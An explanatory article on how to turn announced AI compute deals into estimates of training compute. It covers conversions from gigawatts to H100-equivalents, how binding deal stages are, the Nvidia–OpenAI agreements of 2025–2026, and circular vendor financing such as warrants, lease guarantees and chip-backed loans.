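# What announced compute deals and circular financing tell forecasters about future AI training compute

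## Gigawatts, chips and training compute: the basic terms

AI compute deals are agreements that secure the chips, buildings and electricity AI developers need to train and run their models. Companies announce the size of a deal in gigawatts (billions of watts of electric power), in billions of dollars, or both. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Some deals involve circular financing, in which a chipmaker helps a customer pay by investing in it or guaranteeing its debts, and the customer spends the money on the chipmaker's products.

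A forecaster reading such an announcement wants to know how much training compute will result, whose it will be, and when. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Companies do not announce deals in FLOP, so the forecaster has to convert the figures they do announce.

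Compute is a main input to AI progress. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the compute behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which together could perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The estimate for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is about 2 × 10²¹, more than 250 times as much. Labs can also improve models without more chips, such as through better algorithms, but Epoch AI sees growth in compute as the key physical trend behind frontier progress. It also thinks compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace without an economic transformation. Any forecast of AI capabilities depends heavily on whether and when this growth slows, and deals like those in April are among the earliest public evidence.

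### From announcement to training run

An announced deal must go through several steps before it provides compute for training, and it can shrink, be delayed or pass to another company at any of them. An AI lab signs a contract for capacity, and somebody raises the money. A developer secures a site and a power supply, then constructs the buildings. Once the chips arrive, technicians install and test them. The operator then brings the site into service, usually in stages. Finally, whoever controls the chips decides how many to use for training and how many for other work.

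Different companies do these jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent mostly from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that these three companies, plus Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that OpenAI uses, while Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPU and Trainium. Banks and bond investors lend against the buildings, the chips or the rental contracts. The local utility connects the site to the grid. Where that takes too long, companies have turned to generating power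 on site, typically from natural gas, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

Crusoe develops the Abilene campus, and Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user, so any of the three companies could announce the same gigawatt. Capacity at the campus also arrives gradually. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment could draw 105 megawatts (MW) in September 2025 and 211 MW that December. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a figure of about 824 MW by November 2026. Across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though the 1-year figure is a company's own projection. An announced date may refer to the first building or the last, which can be years apart.

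Even after a data center is running, it may be unclear which company will use its compute in the future. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and trained its Grok 4 model there. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor. A forecaster who counted those chips toward xAI's future models in 2024 could not have foreseen the rental from the original plans.

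### What a gigawatt measures

Facility power is all the electricity a data center can draw, including what goes to cooling and electrical losses. IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment. Companies often announce gigawatts without saying which of the two they mean.

The ratio between them is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless there is site-specific evidence; the typical value across its first set of sites was about 1.3. The PUE that companies publish is an average over a period. It tends to be lower than the peak because cooling systems work hardest on hot days, and the site needs enough capacity for those days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. A forecaster who applied that figure to a facility's maximum capacity would overestimate the number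 of chips.

Nvidia's GB200 generation puts 72 chips, each rated at about 1,200 watts, in a rack the size of a wardrobe. Including its share of the server's other parts, such as ordinary processors and memory, each chip needs 1,833 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Networking and other equipment in the computing halls add 14%, bringing IT power to 2,090 watts per chip. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility must be able to supply about 2,930 watts per chip, nearly two and a half times the chip's own rating.

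Some published gigawatt figures use a third measure, the rated power of the chips alone. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that all AI chips sold through 2025 need about 30 GW. The second estimate covers a somewhat larger stock of chips, but most of the difference is overhead. The 30 GW figure is chip power multiplied by 2.5, so the chips alone account for about 12 GW.

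Even the best disclosure by an AI lab doesn't make clear whether it means IT power or facility power. OpenAI has published its year-end capacity for 2023 (0.2 GW), 2024 (0.6 GW) and 2025 (1.9 GW). Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that these figures refer to IT power and 10% that they refer to facility power. It favors IT power because the industry quotes it more commonly, and because if the figures were facility power, OpenAI would have had surprisingly little compute at the end of 2025, just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

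### From a gigawatt to operations per second

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts other chips to this unit by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵. The 8-bit format stores each number in eight binary digits, and Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use it.

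Misreading either chip speeds or chip counts can put a forecast off by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets normally list speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the listed speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, but most training runs don't use it. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a module with two B200 chips, so "100,000 GB200s" could mean 100,000 chips or 200,000. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources usually mean the individual chips, and the figures here follow that usage.

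Take a data center with 1 GW of facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 and GB200 chips throughout:

1. 1 GW ÷ 1.4 = 714 MW of IT power.
2. 714 MW ÷ 2,090 watts per chip = about 342,000 chips.
3. 342,000 × 2.53, the speed of a GB200 relative to an H100, = about 865,000 H100-equivalents.
4. 865,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations per second.

If the gigawatt already refers to IT power, the first step is unnecessary and the answer rises by 40%, to 2.4 × 10²¹. If the chips are H100s, which need 1,453 watts of IT power each, the answer falls by more than 40%. The table gives the result in H100-equivalents for three chips, including Amazon's Trainium2 as an example of a cloud company's own design.

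| Chip | 1 GW of IT power | 1 GW of facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | 1 GW of facility power, peak PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 688,000 | 574,000 | 492,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 754,000 | 628,000 | 539,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,211,000 | 1,009,000 | 865,000 |

The largest number in the table is about two and a half times the smallest, though every cell is a fair reading of "one gigawatt". The chip generation matters more than the kind of gigawatt. Newer chips will raise the number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt, since a site that opens in 2028 will mostly hold chips more efficient than the GB200. In its data center explainer, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 5 million H100-equivalents on 3.3 GW of facility power, or 1.5 million per gigawatt, which is well above anything in the table.

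OpenAI's growth shows the same effect. In the two years to the end of 2025, its power capacity rose 9.5-fold, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity rose about 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A forecaster who tracked only gigawatts would have missed almost half of the increase in computing capacity.

Other evidence broadly supports the conversion. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* independently estimates that a 400 MW data center could hold at most 2,154 racks of GB200s. That is equivalent to about 388,000 chips per gigawatt of facility power, which is within the range of 342,000 to 399,000 that the method above gives, depending on the PUE. Epoch AI also estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet without using power figures. It divided the company's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by the cost of renting a chip and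 got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million from the power figures.

H100-equivalents measure peak speed, but actual performance also depends on factors such as memory and networking. The gap is widest for inference, which means running finished models for users. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The unit is a better guide to training, though it still gives only an upper limit. At peak speed, the site in the worked example would perform the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 in under three and a half days. A training run's compute is the peak speed of the chips assigned to it, times the duration, times the fraction of peak speed they achieve. An actual run would take longer because that fraction is always below one and the lab would also want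 some of the chips for other work. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, and final training runs are only part of R&D.

Dollar figures can also be converted to gigawatts, though less precisely. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. The cost is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a $300 billion construction program would pay for about 10 GW. This conversion doesn't work for a $300 billion rental contract, because the rental price also covers electricity, staff, interest and the landlord's profit.

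### How much AI compute the world has

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. This assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold; with a lag of two quarters, only 12 million would have been running. The shorter lag looks more likely, because CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of that year it took weeks. With a one-quarter lag, all 20 million would have been running by the end of March 2026.

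Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would bring it to 49 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring the total to about 42 million. Both totals are extrapolations. Nobody has a complete count. Epoch AI's data center database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%.

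The firmest figure for power is the 30 GW of facility capacity needed to run every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load, which is close to New York State's peak demand. Ostrovsky says data center power requirements roughly double each year. If AI's total has grown at that rate, the world's AI chips will need about 50 GW by the end of 2026. Their average draw will be lower because data centers do not always run at full capacity.

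A 10 GW deal is very large by comparison. Ten gigawatts of GB200s would provide 8.6 to 12.1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than half of all the AI compute running at the end of 2025 and five to seven times what OpenAI had then. The deal would also be about a fifth of the roughly 50 GW projected for the 93 large "AI factories" in the International Energy Agency's November 2026 figures, as reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). The largest AI data center operating in November 2026, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of IT power. Delivering 10 GW would take seven to ten more campuses of that size.

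## How binding is the deal? Letters of intent, conditions and signed contracts

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a ten-gigawatt plan, along with an Nvidia investment of up to $100 billion. They had signed only a letter of intent, which mostly does not oblige either side to carry out the plan. Within six months, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had all but ruled out the $100 billion investment. In August 2026, both companies signed binding contracts, but for a different arrangement at a site in Ohio. Before using an announcement to estimate chip numbers, a forecaster should find out what each party has promised and what it would lose by backing out.

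### The ladder of commitment

The stages below run from least to most binding. Deals often skip a stage, and parts of a large deal can be at different stages. Much of the evidence of a deal's stage is in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed in the United States.

| Stage | What a party loses by walking away | Where to find the proof |
|---|---|---|
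| Press report of talks | Nothing | News stories, usually citing unnamed people |
| Letter of intent or memorandum of understanding | Some reputation, and perhaps a fall in its share price | Press release; "risk factors" in SEC filings |
| Framework agreement | Often little until it places an order, then cancellation costs | Notes on commitments in SEC filings |
| Conditional tranches | Nothing on parts whose conditions nobody has met; the full amount on the rest | The contract, or a summary of it in an SEC filing |
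| Signed lease or take-or-pay contract | Years of payments, or damages for stopping them | Tables of future commitments in SEC filings; contracts attached as exhibits; the prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO) |

The dollar amounts in letters of intent can be very large because signing one commits the parties to little. In August 2026 Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with several large capital providers to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. In the quarterly report it filed that month, Nvidia (2026) warned that these and other preliminary arrangements "may not lead to definitive agreements".

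A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders without fixing how much the customer will order. Nvidia reported $279 billion of its own supply and capacity commitments in July 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier. These amounts are not all fixed either, because in some cases Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust the agreements until it places firm orders, though changes may cost it money. A company's reported commitments can therefore include amounts it is still free to reduce.

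Conditional tranches are parts of a deal that each depend on an event, such as the completion of a building. A lease or a take-or-pay contract is more binding, because the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Neither guarantees a start date. Nvidia had signed $25 billion of data center leases for its own use that had not yet begun, and many of the start dates depend on when builders finish.

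Some contracts bind only one side. Nvidia has agreed to buy up to $36 billion of computing capacity from smaller AI cloud companies if they cannot sell it to others. But those companies can stop supplying Nvidia whenever they find customers who will pay more, so forecasters would be wrong to count the $36 billion as capacity reserved for Nvidia.

OpenAI is private and files no quarterly reports, so the best evidence about its contracts usually comes from its listed partners. A listed company must report a major binding agreement outside its ordinary business on a Form 8-K within four business days. A nonbinding letter does not trigger this rule. If the partners' filings show no contract months after a huge announcement, the deal has probably not advanced. The lack of a filing is weaker evidence when the partners are private or the deal is small for them. An IPO prospectus can fill some of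 the gaps because it must describe the company's material contracts.

### Words that weaken a number

The joint announcement that OpenAI (2025) published on September 22 contains most of the phrases to look out for. In it, Nvidia "intends to" invest "up to $100 billion" in stages, "as each gigawatt is deployed".

"Intends to" describes a plan and does not oblige Nvidia to pay. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a $1 billion investment would have been consistent with the announcement. "As each gigawatt is deployed" makes the money depend on construction, so a delay in building would have delayed payment. If Nvidia had paid in equal installments, OpenAI would have received $10 billion for each gigawatt.

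Even with the full $100 billion, OpenAI and its partners would have had to find about $280 billion more. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which puts the planned 10 GW at about $380 billion.

The announcement also refers to "at least 10 gigawatts", but nobody was obliged to reach that figure. Only the first gigawatt had a target date, in the second half of 2026.

Options deserve the same suspicion, because the holder has a right to act but no duty to. In 2026 Nvidia used the phrase "existing and planned commitments", which mixes contracts with intentions. One way to deal with such wording is to work out the least the parties could do without breaking their word. Under the September 2025 letter, that minimum is no new gigawatts and no investment.

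### Nvidia and OpenAI from September 2025 to August 2026

In their September announcement, Nvidia and OpenAI said they looked forward to settling the details "in the coming weeks". Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news. On November 19, Nvidia cautioned in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement with OpenAI (Newsio, 2025).

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, confirmed on December 2 that Nvidia and OpenAI had still not completed a final agreement for their $100 billion deal. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed*, reported that analysts had estimated the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue. Nvidia was separately forecasting about $500 billion of demand for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems over 2025 and 2026, and Kress said this forecast did not include the OpenAI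 deal. OpenAI was still getting its Nvidia chips through cloud partners such as Microsoft and Oracle, though it wanted to buy them directly.

At the end of January 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huang had privately stressed that the $100 billion agreement was nonbinding and had criticized OpenAI's business discipline. According to Fortune (2026), Huang said it was "nonsense" that he was unhappy with OpenAI, but that Nvidia's contribution to the current funding round would not approach $100 billion. The next day he told reporters in Taipei, "It was never a commitment." Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026) quotes the same remarks, in which he said that OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion and that Nvidia would go "one step at a time". He also said the coming investment would probably be Nvidia's largest ever.

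By February 19 Nvidia was close to buying $30 billion of OpenAI shares. *Nvidia Pivots To $30 Billion Direct Stake In OpenAI* (Mishra, 2026) reported that this purchase effectively replaced the plan to invest as OpenAI deployed 10 GW. On March 4 Huang said investing $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public. *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg, 2026) put Nvidia's contribution at $30 billion.

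Reports emerged on July 27 that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's 10 GW campus in Ohio, plus $350 billion of financing for chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) described the guarantee as a lease guarantee for a $500 billion construction project.

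Three weeks later, on August 17, Nvidia announced a signed agreement. It would guarantee up to $105 billion, for leases covering about 4.25 GW.

### What the Ohio contracts require

SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus in Pike County, and an OpenAI affiliate will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced that OpenAI would be the customer for 8 GW of IT power there. Nvidia guarantees the leases for 4.25 GW of this, across nine data centers, and has an option to support the remaining 3.75 GW. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

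The $105 billion is a cap on what Nvidia might have to pay if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia attached the form of the contract to its August quarterly report, with some terms blacked out. It describes the following process:

1. OpenAI's affiliate becomes insolvent, or misses payments and does not make them up in time.
2. SB Energy, if it has the right to end the lease and intends to do so, notifies Nvidia.
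3. Nvidia can take over the lease or name another company to do so. It can also have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have it put the property up for sale, or let the lease end. It may delay this choice for up to a year if it pays certain costs in the meantime.
4. If a new lease or a sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia generally pays the difference, up to the cap.
5. OpenAI reimburses Nvidia for certain losses.

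Nvidia pays only after OpenAI has failed to pay its own bills, which is when OpenAI would be least able to reimburse it. Nvidia acknowledges in its risk factors that it may not recover the money promptly or in full.

Press accounts differed on what Nvidia was guaranteeing. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) described the guarantee as covering rent, while Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026) argued that it covers the value of the buildings. Both are partly right, because Nvidia's payment depends on how much SB Energy can recover from the property, and Nvidia describes its support as limited to defined portions of the lease and power payments.

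Nvidia has signed the guarantees, but they have no effect yet. Each generally begins when its lease does, and Nvidia owes nothing for a default until the building meets agreed conditions for readiness for service. Nvidia expects the first data center to be in service in its fiscal year 2029, which runs from the end of January 2028 to January 2029. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a post published with the announcement, states that the data centers will enter service from 2028 to 2030. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported that the companies expected the first 800 MW by 2028.

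The contract also allows the guarantees to end early. If SB Energy decides that a building is not commercially feasible, SB Energy and Nvidia can agree to abandon the building, which ends its guarantee. A guarantee also ends if OpenAI reaches a satisfactory credit rating or terminates the lease in a way the lease allows. Nvidia did not attach the lease to its filing, so forecasters cannot tell from the filing how easily OpenAI could leave.

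Finally, these contracts cover land, power and buildings, but the chips need separate orders and financing. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems at the 4.25 GW site could include about 1.5 million chips and generate $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. If OpenAI filled the site with GB200s, it would add about 5 million H100-equivalents, about three times its entire fleet at the end of 2025. Chips available in 2028 should provide more compute than that.

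### Taking each headline at face value

A forecaster who relied on the headlines would have been wrong at every stage, sometimes expecting too much and sometimes too little.

| Date | Headline | Error in size | Error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | Nvidia to invest $100 billion as OpenAI deploys 10 GW | By March 2026 Nvidia had put in $30 billion and no longer expected to reach $100 billion | The companies hoped to finalize terms within weeks and never did; only the first gigawatt had a target date |
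| December 2, 2025 | The $100 billion deal still isn't signed | Cutting OpenAI's expected Nvidia compute to zero would have ignored the chips it used through Microsoft and Oracle | Nvidia's forecast for 2025 and 2026 excluded the deal, although the first gigawatt had a 2026 target |
| February 1, 2026 | The investment was "never a commitment" | Nvidia was about to make a $30 billion investment | The cash arrived within weeks, without waiting for construction |
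| February 19, 2026 | Nvidia to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares | Scaling the 10 GW plan down to 3 GW would have been a mistake, because the purchase did not depend on capacity | The purchase gave no date for any data center |
| July 27, 2026 | Nvidia may guarantee $250 billion for a 10 GW campus | The signed guarantees cover up to $105 billion and 4.25 GW of IT power | The first building was at least 18 months from opening |
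| August 17, 2026 | Nvidia guarantees $105 billion | The figure is a limit on Nvidia's losses and does not measure construction spending | The site adds no computing capacity in 2026 or 2027, and reaches 4.25 GW around 2030 if all goes to plan |

Most of the drop from $250 billion to $105 billion can be explained by how much of the campus Nvidia agreed to cover, rather than by a collapse in its confidence. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, linked the drop to concerns about artificial demand for chips. SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build at least 10 GW of power generation, which they expect to support 8 GW of IT power. The 10 GW campus in the July reports and the 8 GW campus in the August announcement are therefore probably the same project, with the first figure measuring power generation and the second measuring IT power.

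If the $250 billion was for the whole campus, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, a guarantee for 4.25 GW would have been $133 billion. About $117 billion of the $145 billion difference therefore comes from covering fewer gigawatts, and the other $28 billion from guaranteeing less per gigawatt. If Nvidia takes up its option on the same terms as the first part, its total exposure will rise to about $198 billion.

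The August figure of $105 billion doesn't show how much anyone will spend on construction, because the guarantee includes power and transmission costs and relates to payments over 20 years. Comparing it with construction costs is therefore misleading. Dividing it by the $38 billion that a gigawatt of IT power costs to build and equip gives 2.8 GW, well short of the 4.25 GW in the contract. Per contracted gigawatt, the guarantee is worth about $25 billion, around twice Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion for the land, buildings and utility works.

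### A rewritten deal can still mean more compute

In March 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the $100 billion investment was dead. Even so, OpenAI would not necessarily have had less compute, because it could still rent Nvidia chips from cloud providers and raise money elsewhere.

OpenAI's capacity kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that IT power at the Abilene campus nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and November 2026. Over the same period, Nvidia gave up the original investment plan, signed the Ohio guarantees and moved the financing onto entirely different terms. Nvidia also said in its August filing that "one AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI usually describes itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers.

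The planned total has not shrunk either. In its August post, Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW of Nvidia compute through 2030, compared with at least 10 GW in the letter of intent. The option in Ohio would raise this to about 16 GW. Nvidia published these numbers while defending the Ohio deal, and not all of the capacity is under contract. The 12 GW may also include some of the 1.9 GW OpenAI already had at the end of 2025, in which case the new capacity would be close to the original 10 GW.

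Nvidia values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion. Its revenue estimate for the Ohio site implies $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, or $424 billion to $565 billion for 12 GW. The $600 billion figure fits 16 GW better, so it appears to include an option that Nvidia has not exercised.

OpenAI's lease in Ohio became firmer over the same period. In late July the only public evidence was press reports of talks. By August 17 there was a 20-year lease, a named builder, a guarantor and a rough schedule, and on August 26 Nvidia published the form of the guarantee. But the capacity that a forecaster could rely on became smaller and its expected date later, as the 10 GW in the reports became 4.25 GW of IT power with a guarantee behind it, due to open between 2028 and 2030. The remaining 3.75 GW is less certain, because SB Energy agreed to the guaranteed leases only on condition that Nvidia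 signed the guarantee, and it may want the same protection for the rest.

Even the firm part may not add 4.25 GW to OpenAI's total capacity, since the company could use Ohio in place of capacity it planned to rent elsewhere. The lease is better evidence that some company will have the capacity. Nvidia expects that another AI lab or a cloud company could take over the site if OpenAI leaves, and the guarantee gives SB Energy some protection while it looks for a new tenant. Forecasters can therefore give the Ohio contracts more weight when estimating the world's AI compute than when estimating OpenAI's.

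## How sellers finance their buyers: investments, warrants, guarantees and chip leases

Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is one form of vendor financing, in which a seller helps a customer buy its product. Sellers also buy shares in their customers, reward large orders with their own shares, promise to rent capacity that a customer cannot fill, and support the debt that pays for chips. These arrangements have spread as spending has outgrown the buyers' cash. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a September paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026. That is about twice their 2025 spending and, for the first time, more than their combined operating cash flow. OpenAI and Anthropic have far less cash. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft noted that neither had a public credit rating,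 so lenders usually want a stronger company to stand behind them.

For a forecaster, the important details are when the seller's money arrives and what has to happen first.

### Paying customers in shares, or for shares

In the simplest arrangement, a supplier buys shares in its customer. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which uses both companies' cloud services and buys their chips, according to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026). Amazon pays cash for Anthropic shares, Anthropic spends some of that cash on Amazon's computing, and Amazon reports that spending as revenue. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI set the pattern. Microsoft and Nvidia have since invested in Anthropic too, and Anthropic agreed to buy more cloud capacity and chips from them.

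An investment like this can keep a customer in business without paying for any particular data center. Anthropic can spend the money on salaries or with another supplier unless a contract restricts its use. The purchase agreement that comes with the investment is therefore better evidence of future compute than the investment itself.

AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI works the other way around, with the supplier giving shares to the customer. It uses a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability* gives the main terms:

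1. OpenAI plans to deploy 6 GW of AMD's Instinct chips.
2. AMD grants OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares, almost 10% of the company, at one cent each.
3. OpenAI receives no shares until it has deployed the first gigawatt.
4. It can get all 160 million only if it buys the full 6 GW and AMD's share price reaches $600.

At $600 a share, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt. The warrant is effectively a rebate, but AMD would pay no cash for it. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost because each would own a smaller part of the company. OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay for later purchases, but it would still need other money for the first gigawatt. In *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, the venture investor David Cahn (2025) wrote that the deal also seemed to depend on technical milestones.

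CoreWeave also gave its customer OpenAI $350 million of stock before going public, and OpenAI later expanded its contracts with CoreWeave to as much as $22.4 billion, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). The shares were worth less than 2% of those contracts, so they can explain only a small part of OpenAI's decision to buy.

### Guaranteeing rent and resale values

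In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold data center capacity through early 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave borrows money to buy Nvidia's chips and rents them out. Because Nvidia will rent some of the capacity that other customers don't take, CoreWeave's lenders can expect some income even if demand is weak. According to Chicago Booth, Nvidia in effect underwrote the resale value of its own hardware, which made the chips acceptable as collateral.

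Nvidia has also rented back servers containing its own chips without waiting for demand to fall short, in a $1.5 billion deal that made it the largest customer of Lambda, another cloud company. Those chips exist and can do useful work, but because Nvidia both sold and rented them, the sale is almost no evidence that anyone else wanted them.

A supplier can also guarantee the rent on a building. Google did this for Lake Mariner, a campus that the developer TeraWulf is building for Anthropic's use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the money:

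1. TeraWulf's project companies borrow $3.2 billion from institutional investors at 7.75% interest and build data centers with 378 MW of IT power.
2. As each building opens, a cloud company called Fluidstack starts paying rent on it under a ten-year lease, which it can extend twice by five years.
3. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity.
4. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt.
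5. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

Google also benefits when Anthropic uses more of its TPU chips. Google's guarantee starts only when the lease does, so the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Epoch AI suspects that the high interest rate partly reflects the risk of construction delays. Nvidia and the neocloud Nscale have a similar deal in Ward County, Texas, with a lease guarantee in exchange for warrants.

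Guarantees can affect which chips go into a building. In November 2026 Google agreed to support Anthropic's rent on another TeraWulf site, in Hawesville, Kentucky, with about 401 MW of computing capacity. The leases run for 20 years and should bring TeraWulf roughly $19 billion. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, found an unusual condition in the form of the contract that prevents Google from withdrawing its support from a lease during the first six years while the building's TPUs are able to use at least half the power set aside for Anthropic's machines. TeraWulf's lenders would therefore want TPUs to stay there, and a forecaster converting the site's megawatts into H100-equivalents should use TPU figures.

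At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the residual value guarantee comes from the tenant, Meta, instead of a supplier. Meta sold 80% of the 2 GW project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. The debt covers about 90% of the project's $30 billion cost. Meta has arranged to rent the campus through five four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. At each renewal, it can give up part of the campus. The owners then offer that part for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the guarantee at $28 billion.

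Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow the money itself. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft estimates the extra cost at over $5 billion, which Meta will pay through its rent. In exchange, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Under US accounting rules, it does not yet record either the future leases or the guarantee as a liability, though it will eventually have to pay one or the other. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls such obligations "shadow borrowing". At the end of 2025, the five largest US hyperscalers had $969 billion of future data center lease commitments, according to Moody's figures cited by Shaping Tomorrow. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not started and so did not appear on their balance sheets.

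The Hyperion financing shows less about Meta's future compute than a forecaster might assume. At $15 billion per gigawatt, it is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $13 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power, so it probably does not include the chips, which Meta would have to pay for separately. The guarantee also protects the lenders without committing Meta to use the site after 2033, when the first lease ends.

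### Leasing chips and borrowing against them

CoreWeave helped establish a market in loans secured on AI chips. In August 2023 it announced a $2.3 billion loan facility led by Magnetar Capital and Blackstone, with Nvidia H100s as collateral. The same two firms led a $7.5 billion facility in May 2024, and in March 2026 CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion facility with an investment-grade rating, according to *The Fab visualizations*. Chicago Booth estimates that specialist compute companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets.

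Lenders have long made similar loans against aircraft, but AI chips lose value faster. Shaping Tomorrow gives AI hardware a useful life of four to six years. A new generation of chips can reduce the collateral's value just when a borrower is struggling, so the lender wants to be repaid quickly or have someone else cover any shortfall.

In other deals, a special-purpose vehicle owns the chips and the AI company leases them. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that xAI was raising $20 billion in this way for its Colossus 2 data center. The vehicle would take on about $12 billion of debt, and Nvidia, which would sell it the chips, was putting in $2 billion of equity. If the vehicle spent all $20 billion on Nvidia's products, Nvidia would be funding a tenth of the purchase.

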